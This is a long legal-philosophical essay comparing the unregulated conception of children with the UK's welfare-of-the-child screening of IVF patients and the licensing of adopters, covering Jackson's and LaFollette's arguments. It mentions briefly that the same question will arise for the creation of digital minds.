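# The double standard between unregulated conception and licensed assisted reproduction, and what it implies for creating digital minds

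## How the law treats sex, fertility treatment and adoption as routes to parenthood

People who conceive a child through sexual intercourse need nobody's approval. A fertility clinic may have to consider the welfare of the future child before it treats a patient, and people who adopt go through a much longer inquiry into their health, money, relationships and past. Emily Jackson, a British scholar of medical law, and other critics call the difference between the rules for sex and for fertility treatment unprincipled. They disagree about whether the state should stop screening fertility patients or start screening everyone, while some writers think it should keep the difference.

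Making digital minds may become a new kind of reproduction. A digital mind is a computer-based system that matters morally for its own sake because of its mental capacities. If people become able to make digital minds, governments will also have to decide whether the makers need a licence, and it would be odd to decide that without asking why most parents do not need one.

Parliament wrote a check on fertility patients into British law in 1990, and a regulator has published guidance on it ever since.

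### Four routes to parenthood in the United Kingdom

Coital conception (conception through intercourse without medical help) involves no check in advance, but the state can act afterwards. In England and Wales, a court can place a child in care if the child is suffering significant harm or is likely to. A prediction of harm can be enough, even at birth, but the court's decision still concerns a child who already exists.

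In *'Not for the faint of heart'*, an essay that grew out of their own experience of adopting, the philosophers McLeod and Botterell use the term parental licensing for rules that generally require people to win approval before they become parents. The state can refuse them even if they have never harmed anyone. Adoption requires such approval. An agency assesses applicants before placing a child with them, and a court then decides whether to make the adoption order. In England and Wales, the Adoption and Children Act 2002 requires both to treat the child's welfare throughout life as their paramount consideration.

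Between sex and adoption lie two kinds of medical help, and the law treats them very differently.

| Route | Who checks the would-be parents | When | On what test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coital conception | Nobody in advance | Child-protection authorities may act later | Significant harm to an actual child |
| Medical help that needs no licence, such as surgery on the fallopian tubes | Nobody in advance, apart from the doctor's view of medical fitness | Child-protection authorities may act later | Significant harm to an actual child |
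| Licensed assisted reproduction, such as IVF | The clinic | Before treatment | Welfare of any child who may be born, with a presumption in favour of treatment |
| Adoption by people outside the family | An adoption agency, then a court | Before the placement, and again before the order | Suitability to adopt, with the child's welfare paramount |

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 determines which fertility treatments need a licence. It requires one to create an embryo outside the human body, or to treat a woman using donor sperm, another woman's eggs, or her own eggs after storage or processing. An operation to repair a fallopian tube involves none of these, so it does not need a licence under the Act.

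The Act does not mention tubal surgery, but it seems safe to read it as not requiring a surgeon to consider the child's welfare before opening a blocked tube. Its definition of "treatment services" is wide enough to include the operation, since it covers any medical, surgical or obstetric service that helps women to carry children. But the welfare duty applies only as a condition of a treatment licence, and the surgeon does not need one. Drugs that induce ovulation in a woman who then conceives through sex are outside the system for the same reason.

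The law requires a check on prospective parents when a clinic handles eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, not whenever someone is infertile or needs medical help to conceive. A surgeon can open a woman's blocked fallopian tubes so that she conceives at home without anyone having to ask what sort of mother she would make, but a clinic that treats the same woman with IVF must first consider the child's welfare. She needs a doctor in both cases, and her partner and home are the same.

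The 1990 Act also requires licensed clinics to keep procedures to ensure they consider treatments that need no licence alongside those that do. A clinic may therefore properly steer a patient towards a treatment for which nobody will assess her as a parent.

Some licensed services also fall outside the welfare condition. Since its amendment, the Act has provided for licences for "non-medical fertility services", which a business offers to help women carry children without giving medical, surgical or obstetric care. A firm that delivers donor sperm would be an example. Its licence imposes duties about records, and about counselling where the sperm is not a partner's, but none about welfare.

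### A licence for the clinic and a check on the patient

In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator that the 1990 Act set up, licenses fertility clinics. Patients do not need a licence. Each licence covers work at particular premises under a named supervisor, whom the Act calls the "person responsible". HFEA staff may enter and inspect the premises, and the HFEA can vary, suspend or revoke the licence.

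One of the licence's conditions concerns parents. Section 13(5) forbids a clinic to treat a woman until it has taken account of the welfare of any child she may have as a result, including the child's need for "supportive parenting", and of any other child the birth may affect, such as an older sibling. The clinic must carry out this welfare assessment or put its licence at risk.

A duty to take account of something is fairly weak. Section 13(5) sets no threshold of harm and does not require clinics to refuse anyone. A clinic could consider a patient's circumstances, worry about them, treat her anyway and still comply with the statute. In adoption, by contrast, the child's welfare takes priority over everything else the agency and the court consider.

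The threshold comes from the HFEA's Code of Practice. Section 25 of the same Act requires the HFEA to maintain the Code and include guidance on the welfare assessment in it. The law on who may have fertility treatment therefore depends partly on the regulator's view, which has changed.

### From "a father" to "supportive parenting"

The version of section 13(5) that Parliament passed in 1990 required clinics to consider "the need of that child for a father". It never barred single women or lesbian couples from treatment, because a clinic could consider that need and still treat them. But it gave clinics a statutory reason to doubt whether to treat a woman without a male partner, which they did not have for a married woman.

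The HFEA published its first Code in 1991. Until 2005, clinics had to contact every patient's general practitioner (GP) routinely, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that reports on fertility and genetics. The HFEA then held a public consultation, *Tomorrow's Children*, and rewrote the guidance. Suzi Leather, the regulator's chair, explained the changes to clinics in a letter of 2 November 2005, *New guidance on Welfare of the Child assessments*, and gave them until 1 January 2006 to comply (Leather, 2005).

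Clinics should now presume in favour of treatment unless they have evidence that the child to be born, or an existing child of the family, is likely to suffer serious medical, physical or psychological harm. They should get medical and social information from the patient, and contact her GP or another agency only if they judge there is a risk of serious harm. Patients who use donor eggs or sperm should go through the same assessment as everyone else, but should also get information about what donor conception involves and be encouraged to tell the child about it early.

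Clinics that had been making enquiries about every patient now treated people unless they found cause for concern, which would usually have to come from the patient's own answers. This was probably the most important change in the history of the provision, but Parliament did not make it, and the word "father" remained in the statute.

Parliament followed three years later with the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*. According to the government's explanatory notes, the Act replaced the child's need for a father with a need for "supportive parenting", both in section 13(5) and in the matching duty to give guidance. The notes leave the definition of supportive parenting to the HFEA.

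A later University of Kent study similarly concluded, according to the Progress Educational Trust's summary, that the change in the law followed a trend the HFEA had already set in successive versions of its Code. The Code had moved away from concern about family form and towards a presumption that every patient should have access unless a particular health condition or habit, such as drug use, gave serious cause for concern.

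The 2008 Act also extended the welfare check to "basic partner treatment", as confirmed in the explanatory note headed *Welfare of the child where basic partner treatment services are provided*. This term means treating a man and a woman together without donor eggs or sperm and without creating an embryo outside the body. The usual example is insemination with the partner's sperm after a laboratory has processed it. Regulations of 2007 had brought these treatments under the HFEA, but at first they were exempt from the welfare condition. A married couple who want only insemination with the husband's processed sperm now face the same assessment as a couple who want IVF.

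Very little remains outside licensing. The 1990 Act does not require a licence to use a partner's sperm that nobody has processed or stored, and it counts a man as a partner if he and the woman declare that they have an intimate physical relationship. But it separately requires authority to procure, test or process sperm for use in treatment, so a clinic could make little use of this exception.

### The Code of Practice in 2026

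The HFEA revised the guidance note on the welfare of the child in the current, ninth edition of its Code in December 2019, according to HFEA's *The updated version of the 9th edition of the Code of Practice* (2019). Version 9.4 followed on 26 October 2023 and changed 17 of the 33 guidance notes. HFEA's *The Code of Practice version 9.4 is now available* (2023) highlights topics including storage, egg sharing and complaints, but not the welfare assessment.

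The ninth edition of the Code is very likely still in force in late 2026. An archived May 2026 copy of the HFEA's portal for clinics, headlined *Choose a Fertility Clinic (CaFC) has been updated* (2026), gives 31 October 2024 as the date of the Code's last update. A test version of the portal that the HFEA also keeps online gives 1 April 2026, but many unrelated pages there have the same date, which looks more like a reset of the website than a new Code.

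Later editions of the HFEA's Code have kept the 2005 approach. They set the threshold at a risk of significant harm or neglect, and tell clinics to presume that would-be parents will be supportive unless there is reasonable cause for concern. Hospitals do not always update their own wording to match. The Belfast Trust's patient leaflet still describes the question as whether a child is likely to face serious medical, physical or psychological harm. Patients there fill in a form, which a doctor reviews and countersigns.

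Some clinics describe their duty in stronger terms than the statute supports. *The Welfare of the Child and Legal parenthood* (Lambert, 2023), a leaflet for patients of the Hewitt Fertility Centre, quotes section 13(5) correctly but then says the law requires the clinic to satisfy itself that it knows of no medical or social reason against offering treatment. A patient could reasonably think she had to pass a test of character, although the Code starts with a presumption in her favour.

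Reform of the 1990 Act has been under discussion for some time, but mostly for reasons other than the welfare assessment in section 13(5). The HFEA has made 15 proposals to modernise the law in four areas: patient safety and good practice, access to donor information, consent, and scientific developments. The welfare assessment is not one of these areas, and the HFEA would probably have said so if it wanted to drop it. In the summer of 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority was still urging the government to give the fertility regulator more flexible powers, according to the HFEA's newsletter to clinics. Section 13(5) looks likely to survive this round of reform, and it is uncertain whether the reforms will reach Parliament.

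### Ontario and Italy

Other countries regulate these routes differently. According to McLeod and Botterell, the state in Ontario screens people who want to adopt but not fertility patients, although individual clinics may choose to screen their patients.

When the essay was written, Ontario screened adopters extensively. A social worker carried out a home study over several meetings, with references, a medical examination and criminal record checks. The study covered the applicants' family background, relationships, finances, reasons for adopting and expectations of the child. Applicants also had to take 28 to 32 hours of parenting classes. The classes cost $1,400 for a couple and the home study upwards of $2,500, which applicants paid themselves unless they were adopting through the public system. Approval covered one adoption and lapsed after two years. After the adoption, the social worker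 visited four times and reported to the province. Ontario has since replaced the child-welfare statute that governed this process, so these details describe the system as it was then.

Not every adopter goes through this screening. A step-parent, grandparent, aunt or uncle who adopts a child living in Ontario applies to a family court and needs no agency or licence. So even within adoption, screening depends partly on the adopter's relationship to the child.

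McLeod and Botterell believe that most Western jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, license only people who adopt from outside the family. In a footnote, they allow for a British exception where the child comes from embryo donation or surrogacy. That exception is too narrow, because section 13(5) covers every woman whom a clinic treats under a treatment licence, including one who uses her own eggs and her husband's sperm. They therefore misclassify Britain, though this does not affect what they say about Ontario.

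Italy restricts access to assisted reproduction by type of family. Article 5 of its Law 40 of 2004 limits it to adult couples of opposite sex who are married or living together, of potentially fertile age and both alive. The law excludes single women and same-sex couples without requiring any assessment of whether they would be good parents. In 2025 the Constitutional Court upheld the exclusion of single women but accepted that the legislature could lift it.

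Even the British wording of 1990 was mild compared with Italy's law, since it gave clinics a factor to consider and excluded no one. Depending on who asks for it, the same IVF cycle can be available without a state check in Ontario, subject to an individual assessment in Manchester and banned outright in Milan. The technique itself does not determine how much scrutiny its users should get.

### Bodies, decisions and two kinds of right

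Much of the argument about these differences depends on what people mean by "reproductive rights", a term that covers at least two separate interests.

Bodily integrity is the right not to have one's body interfered with without consent. Compulsory contraception and forced abortion would both violate it. Decisional privacy is the freedom to make certain personal decisions without having to justify them to others. Whether to have a child is the standard example. The two are often at stake together, but fertility treatment can involve decisional privacy alone. A doctor who declines to create an embryo in a dish has not touched the patient's body, but the patient has still had to justify a decision that people who conceive through sex make in private.

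Philosophers also distinguish negative rights, which require others not to interfere, from positive rights, which require someone to help. McLeod and Botterell note in a footnote that if procreative rights are merely negative, the state must not interfere with women's pregnancies but may control who gets assisted reproduction.

That step is less straightforward than it looks, because fertility patients can ask for two different things. A patient who wants the health service to pay for her IVF is asking for help. If she has found a clinic willing to treat her at her own expense and wants the state not to interfere, she is appealing only to a right to be left alone. Section 13(5) applies whoever is paying.

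## The case for ending the screening of fertility patients

Much of the case against welfare assessments comes from work that Emily Jackson published between 2001 and 2003, when clinics still routinely contacted patients' GPs and the statute still mentioned a child's need for a father. She began with a book, *Regulating Reproduction* (2001). According to *Reform of the pre-conception welfare principle*, an account by the London School of Economics, where she worked, she argued that the state needs a better reason to interfere with a decision to have a child than the ease of doing so. *Conception and the irrelevance of the welfare principle* (2002) proposed that Parliament delete section 13(5), and *Fertility treatment* (2003) presented the argument to general readers.

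Jackson set aside the provision's uneven effect on single and lesbian women and objected to the assessment itself. She thought Parliament had never argued for it. Lord Mackay, then Lord Chancellor, introduced the amendment that became section 13(5) by appealing to the role of children's welfare in the law about children, and every peer who gave an opinion welcomed it. Peers and MPs disagreed about whether clinics should treat women without male partners, but not about whether clinics should consider the future child's welfare. Jackson believed they had taken a principle suited to deciding where a child should live after a divorce and applied it, without much thought, to whether the child should be conceived at all.

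She argued that the provision is unjust, because nobody expects fertile people to prove that they will be adequate parents. She also called it disingenuous, because clinicians have neither the training nor the information to judge parents, and incoherent, because English courts almost always treat existence as better than non-existence. Only the charge of injustice depends on comparing fertility patients with people who conceive through sex.

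### Couples A and B

Jackson imagines two couples who stop using contraception in order to have a child. Couple A conceives within a few months. Couple B has not conceived after 18 months, and tests show that the woman's fallopian tubes are blocked. Her doctors recommend IVF, and the couple will pay the full cost themselves. Before the first cycle, the clinic must judge whether couple B are fit to be parents, but nobody assesses couple A.

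There is no reason to think that a woman with blocked fallopian tubes will be a worse mother. Jackson adds that a fertile couple could be crack addicts and known child abusers whose six previous children are all in care. Social workers might remove a seventh child at birth, but nobody could stop the couple from conceiving it.

She infers that the law ranks three interests, from strongest to weakest:

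1. Fertile people's bodily integrity and sexual privacy.
2. The welfare of future children.
3. Infertile people's decisional privacy.

Jackson asks how it could be fair for concern about a future child's welfare to stop a couple who need fertility treatment from trying to conceive, but not a couple who can conceive without it.

A defender of the law could accept the ranking as reasonable. To stop couple A, the state would have to force contraception or sterilisation on them. It refuses to sterilise even violent child abusers, but that doesn't imply that their decision to have another child deserves any respect. On this view, couple A's only protection is their right against bodily interference. Nobody is interfering with couple B's bodies, so they have lost nothing that couple A had a right to.

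Jackson replies that we should leave couple A alone both because interference would usually violate their bodies and sexual privacy and because it would take away a decision that is central to directing their own lives. Couple B have just as strong an interest in making that decision. She cites *Eisenstadt v Baird*, a 1972 case in which Justice Brennan of the US Supreme Court wrote that government should not intrude without good reason on the decision whether to have a child. She also assumes that fertility is a matter of luck and that wanting children is not a trivial desire, which few people would dispute.

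Jackson's ranking is too simple, but correcting it strengthens her complaint about British law. If couple B had tubal surgery instead of IVF, the Act would not apply to them, even though a surgeon could question them and turn them away without touching either of them. The law therefore protects the decisional privacy of some infertile people and not others. Anyone defending the screening has to justify this difference in treatment, and cannot do so by appealing to bodily integrity.

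### Whether a paying patient is only asking to be left alone

Jackson does not claim that anyone has a right to fertility treatment. The NHS may be unable to fund couple B, or doctors may find no suitable treatment for them. A doctor could properly refuse a patient who was a child or could not give valid consent. Doctors may also consider whether a technique is safe for the children it produces, just as they may refuse to give a pregnant woman a drug that causes birth defects.

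She also doesn't think every decision to have a child is a good one. She quotes Alexander Capron, then an ethics director at the World Health Organization, who thought people could criticise a selfish or rash decision to have children without giving that criticism legal force.

The obvious objection is that a right against interference does not entitle couple B to anyone's help. Jackson answers that they want the state to remove an obstacle it has put between them and the clinic, section 13(5), rather than to help them. Any patient who pays for her own treatment could give the same answer.

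Couple B still need other people to collect the eggs and create the embryos, but this does not turn their claim into a demand for help from the state. Someone who wants to buy a book also needs a bookseller. If the government forbade shops to sell books until they had assessed each customer's character, it would be interfering with readers, even though no reader has a right to make a shop stock a particular book. Couple B's claim is likewise a claim against interference, provided the clinic is willing to treat them.

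This answers the objection but doesn't show that the check is wrong. Gun shops are willing sellers too, and governments make them check their customers because other people could get hurt. Once Jackson has established that section 13(5) is interference, the state owes couple B a justification, and it offers the welfare of the child. She needs a separate argument that this justification is a bad one. Her charge of injustice therefore depends more on her charge of incoherence than the order of her article suggests.

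The clinic's staff may also have their own reasons for asking questions. In a short 2005 article, *Parenthood should be regarded as a right*, Boivin and Pennings argue that medical staff who help people have children become partly responsible for those children's welfare, and so may decide for themselves whether they can justify helping. But because parenthood matters so much to people, Boivin and Pennings think doctors have a prima facie duty to help and should refuse only on strong evidence that the child will be harmed. If they are right, a doctor may have a good reason to ask couple B some questions, but it does not follow that Parliament should order every doctor to ask them.

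Jackson would leave such refusals to individual conscience. Section 38 of the 1990 Act protects people who conscientiously object to taking part in an activity the Act governs. If doctors who think a patient unfit to be a parent had to rely on this section, she argues, they would have to admit that they were making a personal moral judgement. They can currently present that judgement as an objective finding about a child's welfare.

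A clinic's lawyer might doubt that section 38 covers such a refusal, because a doctor who performs IVF every day objects to the particular patient rather than the activity. Doctors could also still judge Couple B, and a doctor's conscience is harder to challenge than a published threshold of harm. The proposal would, however, end the routine questioning of everyone else, and a couple refused by one doctor could try another who had no statutory duty to screen them.

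### The comparison with eugenics

Some people regret that the state cannot check most parents before they conceive, and think it should at least check those who come to a clinic. Jackson says this view has much in common with the arguments of early twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to discourage people they considered defective from having children. She points to Baroness Elles, who supported the amendment in the House of Lords because she wanted to discourage people from having children without the necessary family structure and money.

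She argues that eugenics was wrong both because it involved compulsory sterilisation and because the state judged who should be allowed to reproduce. That seems right. A government that refused marriage licences to "unfit" couples to keep them from having children would be doing something objectionable even if it never operated on anyone. So the comparison with eugenics does help her against someone who thinks only bodily interference is wrong.

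The comparison with eugenics is less effective against the current British rules. Eugenicists wanted to improve society as a whole, while section 13(5), as Jackson accepts, is about the lives of individual children. A clinic that refuses a man who has repeatedly injured his children is responding to what he has done and may do again. Family courts make similar judgements about existing children, and few people call that eugenics. Jackson's comparison fits Baroness Elles's remarks about money and family structure much better than it fits a threshold of significant harm.

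### How much a short check intrudes

The assessment Jackson attacked was more demanding than today's. Clinics commonly asked whether patients had ever had mental health problems, received counselling or taken antidepressants, and whether they had a criminal record or had had a child taken into care. Some asked how long a couple had been together, where they lived and who would look after the child. Clinics could also draw conclusions if a patient refused to let them contact her GP. Even so, Jackson called the scrutiny "mildly intrusive", though in the same paragraph she called the experience humiliating.

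Under today's lighter rules, the HFEA offers clinics a short form with questions about harm to children, violence or serious conflict at home, physical and mental health, inherited disorders, drugs and alcohol, and anything else that might put a child at risk. Most patients can presumably complete it quickly and hear no more about it.

O'Donovan (2022), in *Why uterine transplantation requires us to rethink the role*, responds to the suggestion that screening is only a minor inconvenience. She argues that a discriminatory policy is no less discriminatory because some people find its effects less disruptive. She is right about equal treatment, since couple A still fill in no form. But the size of the burden affects whether the state can justify it, and a few questions need a weaker justification than a home visit.

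For some patients, though, the burden is considerable. A woman with no relevant history loses only a few minutes, but one who had a serious breakdown ten years ago, or whose first child went into care when she was nineteen, has to disclose it, however short the check, to people who may then refuse to help her have a baby. Patients like her have the strongest complaint against the present system, and they are also the ones its defenders most want to ask about.

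O'Donovan also worries that some NHS funding bodies have used the duty to consider welfare as a way to ration treatment. Her main example is a policy reported in 2019, under which six bodies in South East London refused to fund fertility treatment for single women, citing disadvantage to mother and child. They relied on an internal document that described single mothers as a "burden to society". But deleting section 13(5) would not have stopped this policy because, as she says herself, it was a blanket rule about funding, and nobody told clinics to reject single women at the welfare assessment.

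### Treating like patients alike

Boivin and Pennings make a more modest argument about fairness, which compares fertility patients with each other instead of with fertile couples. If a clinic refuses one group of patients because of a risk to the child but accepts others who pose the same or a greater risk, the first group can complain of unjust discrimination, even if nobody has a positive right to treatment. For example, a clinic that turned away older women because they might die while their children were young would have to explain why it accepted younger women with an equally short life expectancy.

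This avoids the hardest part of Jackson's case. Boivin and Pennings agree with her that the state should almost never interfere with natural reproduction, because the violation of privacy and bodily integrity would outweigh the harm prevented. But they think the position changes radically when people need medical help, and they would keep a welfare standard for patients, based on evidence about children and applied to everyone who meets the same description. Their argument therefore supports better screening. A clinic could meet their standard by refusing both groups, which would be consistent but would not help couple B.

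### The Commons committee and the regulator

Jackson joined the HFEA in 2003, partly because of her published work. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee was then holding a long inquiry into reproductive technology. According to Times Higher Education's *Evidence on Human Reproductive Technologies and the Law* (2005), she gave oral evidence in January 2005 as one of three HFEA representatives. The committee's report, published on 24 March 2005, quoted her on privacy and bodily integrity soon after a passage from John Stuart Mill.

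The committee agreed with much of her case. It concluded that the welfare provision discriminated against the infertile, was impossible to implement and did little of proven value for children. It also said that requiring an assessment only for treatments that involved donated sperm or fertilisation outside the body was illogical. If staff thought a child would be at risk, they could alert social services early, as they could with any other pregnancy.

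The committee's recommendation was less radical than Jackson's. It wanted to abolish the provision "in its current form" but keep a minimum threshold, a risk of "unpreventable and significant harm". Local clinical ethics committees would deal with difficult cases. The MPs wanted this handled through good medical practice instead of legislation, but doctors would still have to find out whether a patient crossed the threshold, so Couple B might well have faced some questions under this plan too.

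The Progress Educational Trust's *UK committee split over reproductive technology report* lists six MPs on the committee who backed the report, including the chairman, Ian Gibson, and five who rejected it, with Labour and Conservative members on both sides. The dissenters complained of "an extreme libertarian approach from the start" and said the report was light on ethics and too dismissive of public opinion. A journal article, *Further comment on the House of Commons' report* (2005), praised the report's support for reproductive liberty and regretted the compromises with members who favoured more state intrusion.

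The split was also procedurally unusual. In *Hot flush over HRT*, Key (2005), one of the MPs who backed the report, called the events around its publication unprecedented and said that dissenting members would normally produce a minority report. According to The Independent, Evan Harris, another supporter, said the dissenters might have got a different report if they had turned up to debate it. The majority of one and the argument about attendance gave ministers little political cover for abolition.

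Ministers replied that August in the UK Government's *Human Reproductive Technologies and the Law* (2005). They called the welfare of children a central tenet of the 1990 Act and said that concern for the adults involved could not always protect children. They admitted that fair and objective rules on the subject were extremely difficult to write, and promised to consult the public.

Ministers also disagreed with the committee about the burden of proof. The committee thought that critics of a technology should demonstrate harm before the state restricted it. Ministers thought the state should consider possible harms to future children even if nobody could demonstrate them in advance. Under the committee's approach, couple B should get treatment unless there is evidence against them, whereas the government's approach gives the state a reason to look for such evidence.

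Parliament kept the duty when it amended the Act in 2008. According to the Progress Educational Trust, it spent eight of its 80 hours of debate on section 13(5), and replacing the reference to the need for a father was particularly controversial. Jackson's proposal to delete the whole provision failed, although the assessment had become much lighter by then.

LSE claims that Jackson's research caused that change, but it did so in a case study for a national assessment of university research, where it had every reason to emphasise her influence. The best evidence is a testimonial from Lisa Jardine, who chaired the HFEA from 2008 to 2012, when Jackson was her deputy. Jardine said that Jackson's arguments had directly shaped the regulator's decisions, but described them as one of several factors behind the move towards presuming that patients would be supportive parents. Jardine also became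 chair three years after the most important change, the 2005 guidance. Jackson was already a member of the HFEA in 2005 and probably influenced the guidance, but it is hard to tell how much.

Couple B still have to answer questions that couple A do not, and Jackson objected to that difference as well as to the number of questions. Her argument therefore does not support LSE's further claim that patients no longer face an intrusive and discriminatory procedure.

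### Womb transplants

O'Donovan writes mainly about womb transplants, a treatment that did not exist when Jackson wrote. Surgeons can give a womb to a woman who was born without one or has lost hers, but they do not connect it to her fallopian tubes. She can therefore become pregnant only through IVF, and the clinic that provides it must carry out a welfare assessment.

If surgeons learn to connect the tubes, she may be able to conceive through sex. The operation would then fall outside the welfare duty, as tubal surgery does, and the check would no longer apply, even though nobody had decided that it was unnecessary.

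O'Donovan explains why it would be difficult for Parliament to close this gap by licensing surgery whenever its purpose is to help a woman have a child. Surgeons remove fibroids both to restore fertility and to relieve pain or heavy bleeding. If only fertility operations needed an assessment, patients and doctors could avoid it by saying the operation was for pain. If every operation that might restore fertility needed one, a woman who had no plans for children would have to pass a parenting check before a surgeon could treat her bleeding. There is also no obvious reason to stop at surgery, since drugs and many other treatments help women conceive.

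The HFEA's Code says that centres offering unlicensed fertility treatments may find its welfare guidance "helpful", which leaves each centre to decide whether to use it.

Donated wombs are also scarce, so someone must decide who gets one, a problem that doesn't arise with couple B. A patient who asks for one is asking for more than to be left alone. Bayefsky and Berkman, whose proposal O'Donovan discusses, would require candidates to meet a minimum standard of parenting capacity, including checks of their criminal records and finances. Bruno and Arora have suggested a fuller assessment, closer to the one adopters undergo, and at first wanted to use it to rank candidates as well.

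O'Donovan rejects these proposals. Patients could pass one assessment at the fertility clinic, create embryos and then fail a second assessment with different standards. Ranking would be worse, because assessors would have to score imagined families against each other. A single woman who posed no significant risk to a child could lose her place to a couple who seemed closer to the assessors' ideal. These are good reasons not to use parenting ability to allocate wombs, but they do not rest on a right to be left alone, and Jackson's argument about couple B would not have been enough here.

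O'Donovan thinks the general case against the welfare assessment is robust, but that abolition is politically unrealistic because child welfare matters so much elsewhere in the law. She also opposes extending the assessment to all fertility treatment, which would be consistent but intrusive and probably unworkable. Rejecting both options keeps Parliament's line between licensed and unlicensed treatment, with no good explanation of why people should be assessed as parents only when their treatment is licensed.

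## The case for licensing all parents

Jackson showed that couple B must answer questions nobody asks couple A, and concluded that clinics should stop asking them. But the state could also remove the inconsistency by assessing everybody before they become parents. Either way, couple B could no longer complain of unequal treatment.

Jackson therefore also needs the premise that couple A's treatment is the correct one, and she defends it by appealing to the importance of the decision to have a child. Someone who thinks first of the six children already in care in her example may decide that couple A's freedom is the mistake. The example is realistic. Hadsell (2026), in *Why (and How) States Protect Children*, complains that American states make biological parents the legal parents of a newborn even if they have lost custody of other children or have a severe drug addiction when the child is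 born.

### LaFollette's argument from other licences

Hugh LaFollette (1980), in *Licensing Parents*, made the best-known case for assessing everybody. He starts with activities for which almost everyone already accepts a licence, such as driving, practising medicine and dispensing drugs. He thinks we license them because they share three features:

1. The activity can seriously harm other people.
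2. Doing it safely takes a competence that not everyone has.
3. A moderately reliable test can establish who has it.

If an activity has the first two features, licensing it is desirable in theory. If it also has the third, the state ought to license it, all things considered.

He argues that parenting has all three. He cites estimates that American parents physically abused or neglected more than half a million children a year, and he thinks many people plainly lack the knowledge, temperament or stability to bring up a child. He is less sure about the test, and claims only that researchers could develop an accurate one. He wants it to identify just the very bad parents, those who will abuse or neglect their children.

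One objection is that people have a right to have children, and nobody needs a licence to exercise a right. LaFollette answers that this right, like the right to drive, is conditional. On his view, people have it only if they will meet minimal standards, so refusing a licence to someone who would beat her children doesn't deny her anything she has a right to.

That works for people who really would be dangerous, but not for competent people who fail the test, and LaFollette accepts that there would be some. If he said that they too have no right until they pass, then nobody today would have a right to bring up their own children, since nobody has passed, as Shields (2020) points out in *Parental Licensing as Harm Reduction*. So a competent parent who fails loses something she had a right to, and LaFollette has to justify taking it from her.

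The state sometimes confines people with a mental illness because they may be dangerous. Refusing someone a parenting licence is a relatively minor restraint by comparison, he says, because that person could still vote, campaign and speak freely, and could have counselling and apply again.

This is the weakest step in the paper. A woman whose baby has been adopted will not get the baby back if she passes the test on her third attempt. LaFollette says in a footnote that a test must be extremely accurate if the restraint is heavy and the possible harm small, but can be much less accurate if the restraint is light and the possible harm great. Licensing parents is a heavy restraint meant to prevent great harm, and the footnote does not cover that combination.

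Shields argues that the state could justify even a heavy restraint, because a child's interest in not being abused far outweighs an adult's interest in the rewards of parenthood. He thinks a moderately accurate scheme could be right even if the adults it disappointed far outnumbered the children it saved. But if the state takes a baby from a competent mother who failed a test, the baby may suffer from the separation too.

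LaFollette is mainly concerned with a licence to rear children, so couple A could still conceive whenever they liked. He suggests that instead of punishing unlicensed parents, the state might simply place their babies for adoption. In England, his licence would mainly change the burden of proof. At present the local authority has to show that couple A are likely to harm the baby, whereas under a licence couple A would have to show in advance that they were fit to keep it.

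### Adoption as a precedent

LaFollette expects readers to find his proposal extreme, and replies that they already accept licensing for adoption. Agencies sometimes reject people who would have been good parents, and we put up with this because we would rather turn away some suitable adopters than let just anyone adopt. If we are right to screen adopters, LaFollette says, we are "rationally compelled" to protect children from their biological parents in the same way.

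LaFollette also thinks adoption shows that screening works. Adoptees made up at least 2% of American children, but adoptive parents accounted for only 0.4% of the cases in a study of abused children, from which he calculates that biological parents were five times as likely to be abusive. The two percentages come from different sources, and even if both are right, they don't show that screening caused the difference. LaFollette himself says that people who want to adopt are less likely than biological parents to maltreat children, which would keep the figure low even without screening. McLeod and Botterell make the same point, and report that by 2010 LaFollette was claiming only that adopted children were less than half as likely to suffer maltreatment.

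LaFollette's comparison with adoption, like Jackson's comparison with sex, doesn't establish which group's treatment should be the standard. Jackson would extend couple A's freedom to couple B, while LaFollette would extend the scrutiny of adopters to everyone. A reader could accept that adopters and biological parents are alike and conclude that agencies should ask adopters fewer questions. Only LaFollette's argument about driving and medicine counters that conclusion, so the adoption comparison adds less to his case than it first seems to.

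### What LaFollette changed in 2010

LaFollette returned to the subject thirty years later in *Licensing parents revisited*, where he relied more on the comparison with licensed professionals. Doctors and lawyers have a special relationship with people who are highly vulnerable to them, and he thinks the state should protect such people from incompetence. Parents fit this description better than drivers do. Children may be even worse placed than patients. As Pušić (2016) says in *A Non-Ethical Argument Against Parental Licensing*, a patient who doubts a diagnosis can change doctors, but a child cannot ask social services for new parents.

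LaFollette had already suggested using incentives instead of prohibition in 1980. He wrote that he was "not wedded" to a strict licence, and he preferred tax breaks for licensed parents and closer scrutiny of unlicensed ones if these would protect children well enough. The 2010 paper seems to lean further towards incentives. Kianpour (2023), in *The Kids Aren't Alright*, cites it as a defence of both licensing and monitoring, in which social workers or health staff regularly visit families.

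Jurgen De Wispelaere and Daniel Weinstock (2012), in *Licensing Parents to Protect Our Children?*, grant that the duty to promote children's welfare makes a prima facie case for licensing. But they argue that LaFollette can escape the problems with his proposal only by revising it until the licence is "effectively obsolete", and that he implicitly did so in 2010. If unlicensed people may still bring up children, and social workers visit to check on the children, then it is the visits that protect them, and the licence is little more than a qualification for a tax break. De Wispelaere and Weinstock see little merit in licensing biological parents as a practical policy, and they also question the licensing of adoptive and foster parents.

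Shields points out that financial incentives would put the most pressure on poor parents to take an unreliable test, because they would need the money most, while richer parents could afford to skip it. Such a scheme would replace the double standard between couples A and B with one based on income.

### Reasons for assessing only adopters

McLeod and Botterell examine several reasons for screening only adopters and conclude that each either fails to justify the screening or also justifies screening other people.

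McLeod and Botterell find no good evidence for the suspicion that parents are more likely to harm a child who is not biologically theirs. If it were true, it would also be a reason to screen people who conceive with donated eggs or sperm. Adopted children may have special needs, but so do many other children, and nobody licenses their parents. McLeod and Botterell think such needs are at most a reason to offer adopters classes, which should be compulsory only if they are also compulsory for other parents in the same position.

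The political theorist Daniel Engster gives a more practical reason. He thinks that licensing biological parents would place too great a burden on women, especially those with unplanned pregnancies, so the state should settle for licensing adopters. McLeod and Botterell take this seriously, but reply that nobody gets pregnant by accident through IVF, so the state could license fertility patients as easily as adopters. If they are right, Engster's argument groups couple B with adopters, which Jackson would strongly oppose.

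It might also matter that biological parents can say a licence would take *their* child from them, whereas adopters usually have no claim to a particular child. But some do. When McLeod and Botterell were writing, many jurisdictions made a woman adopt the baby her female partner had given birth to. And even if adopters can't raise this objection to a test, that isn't a good reason to test them. An agency could match them with children without testing them.

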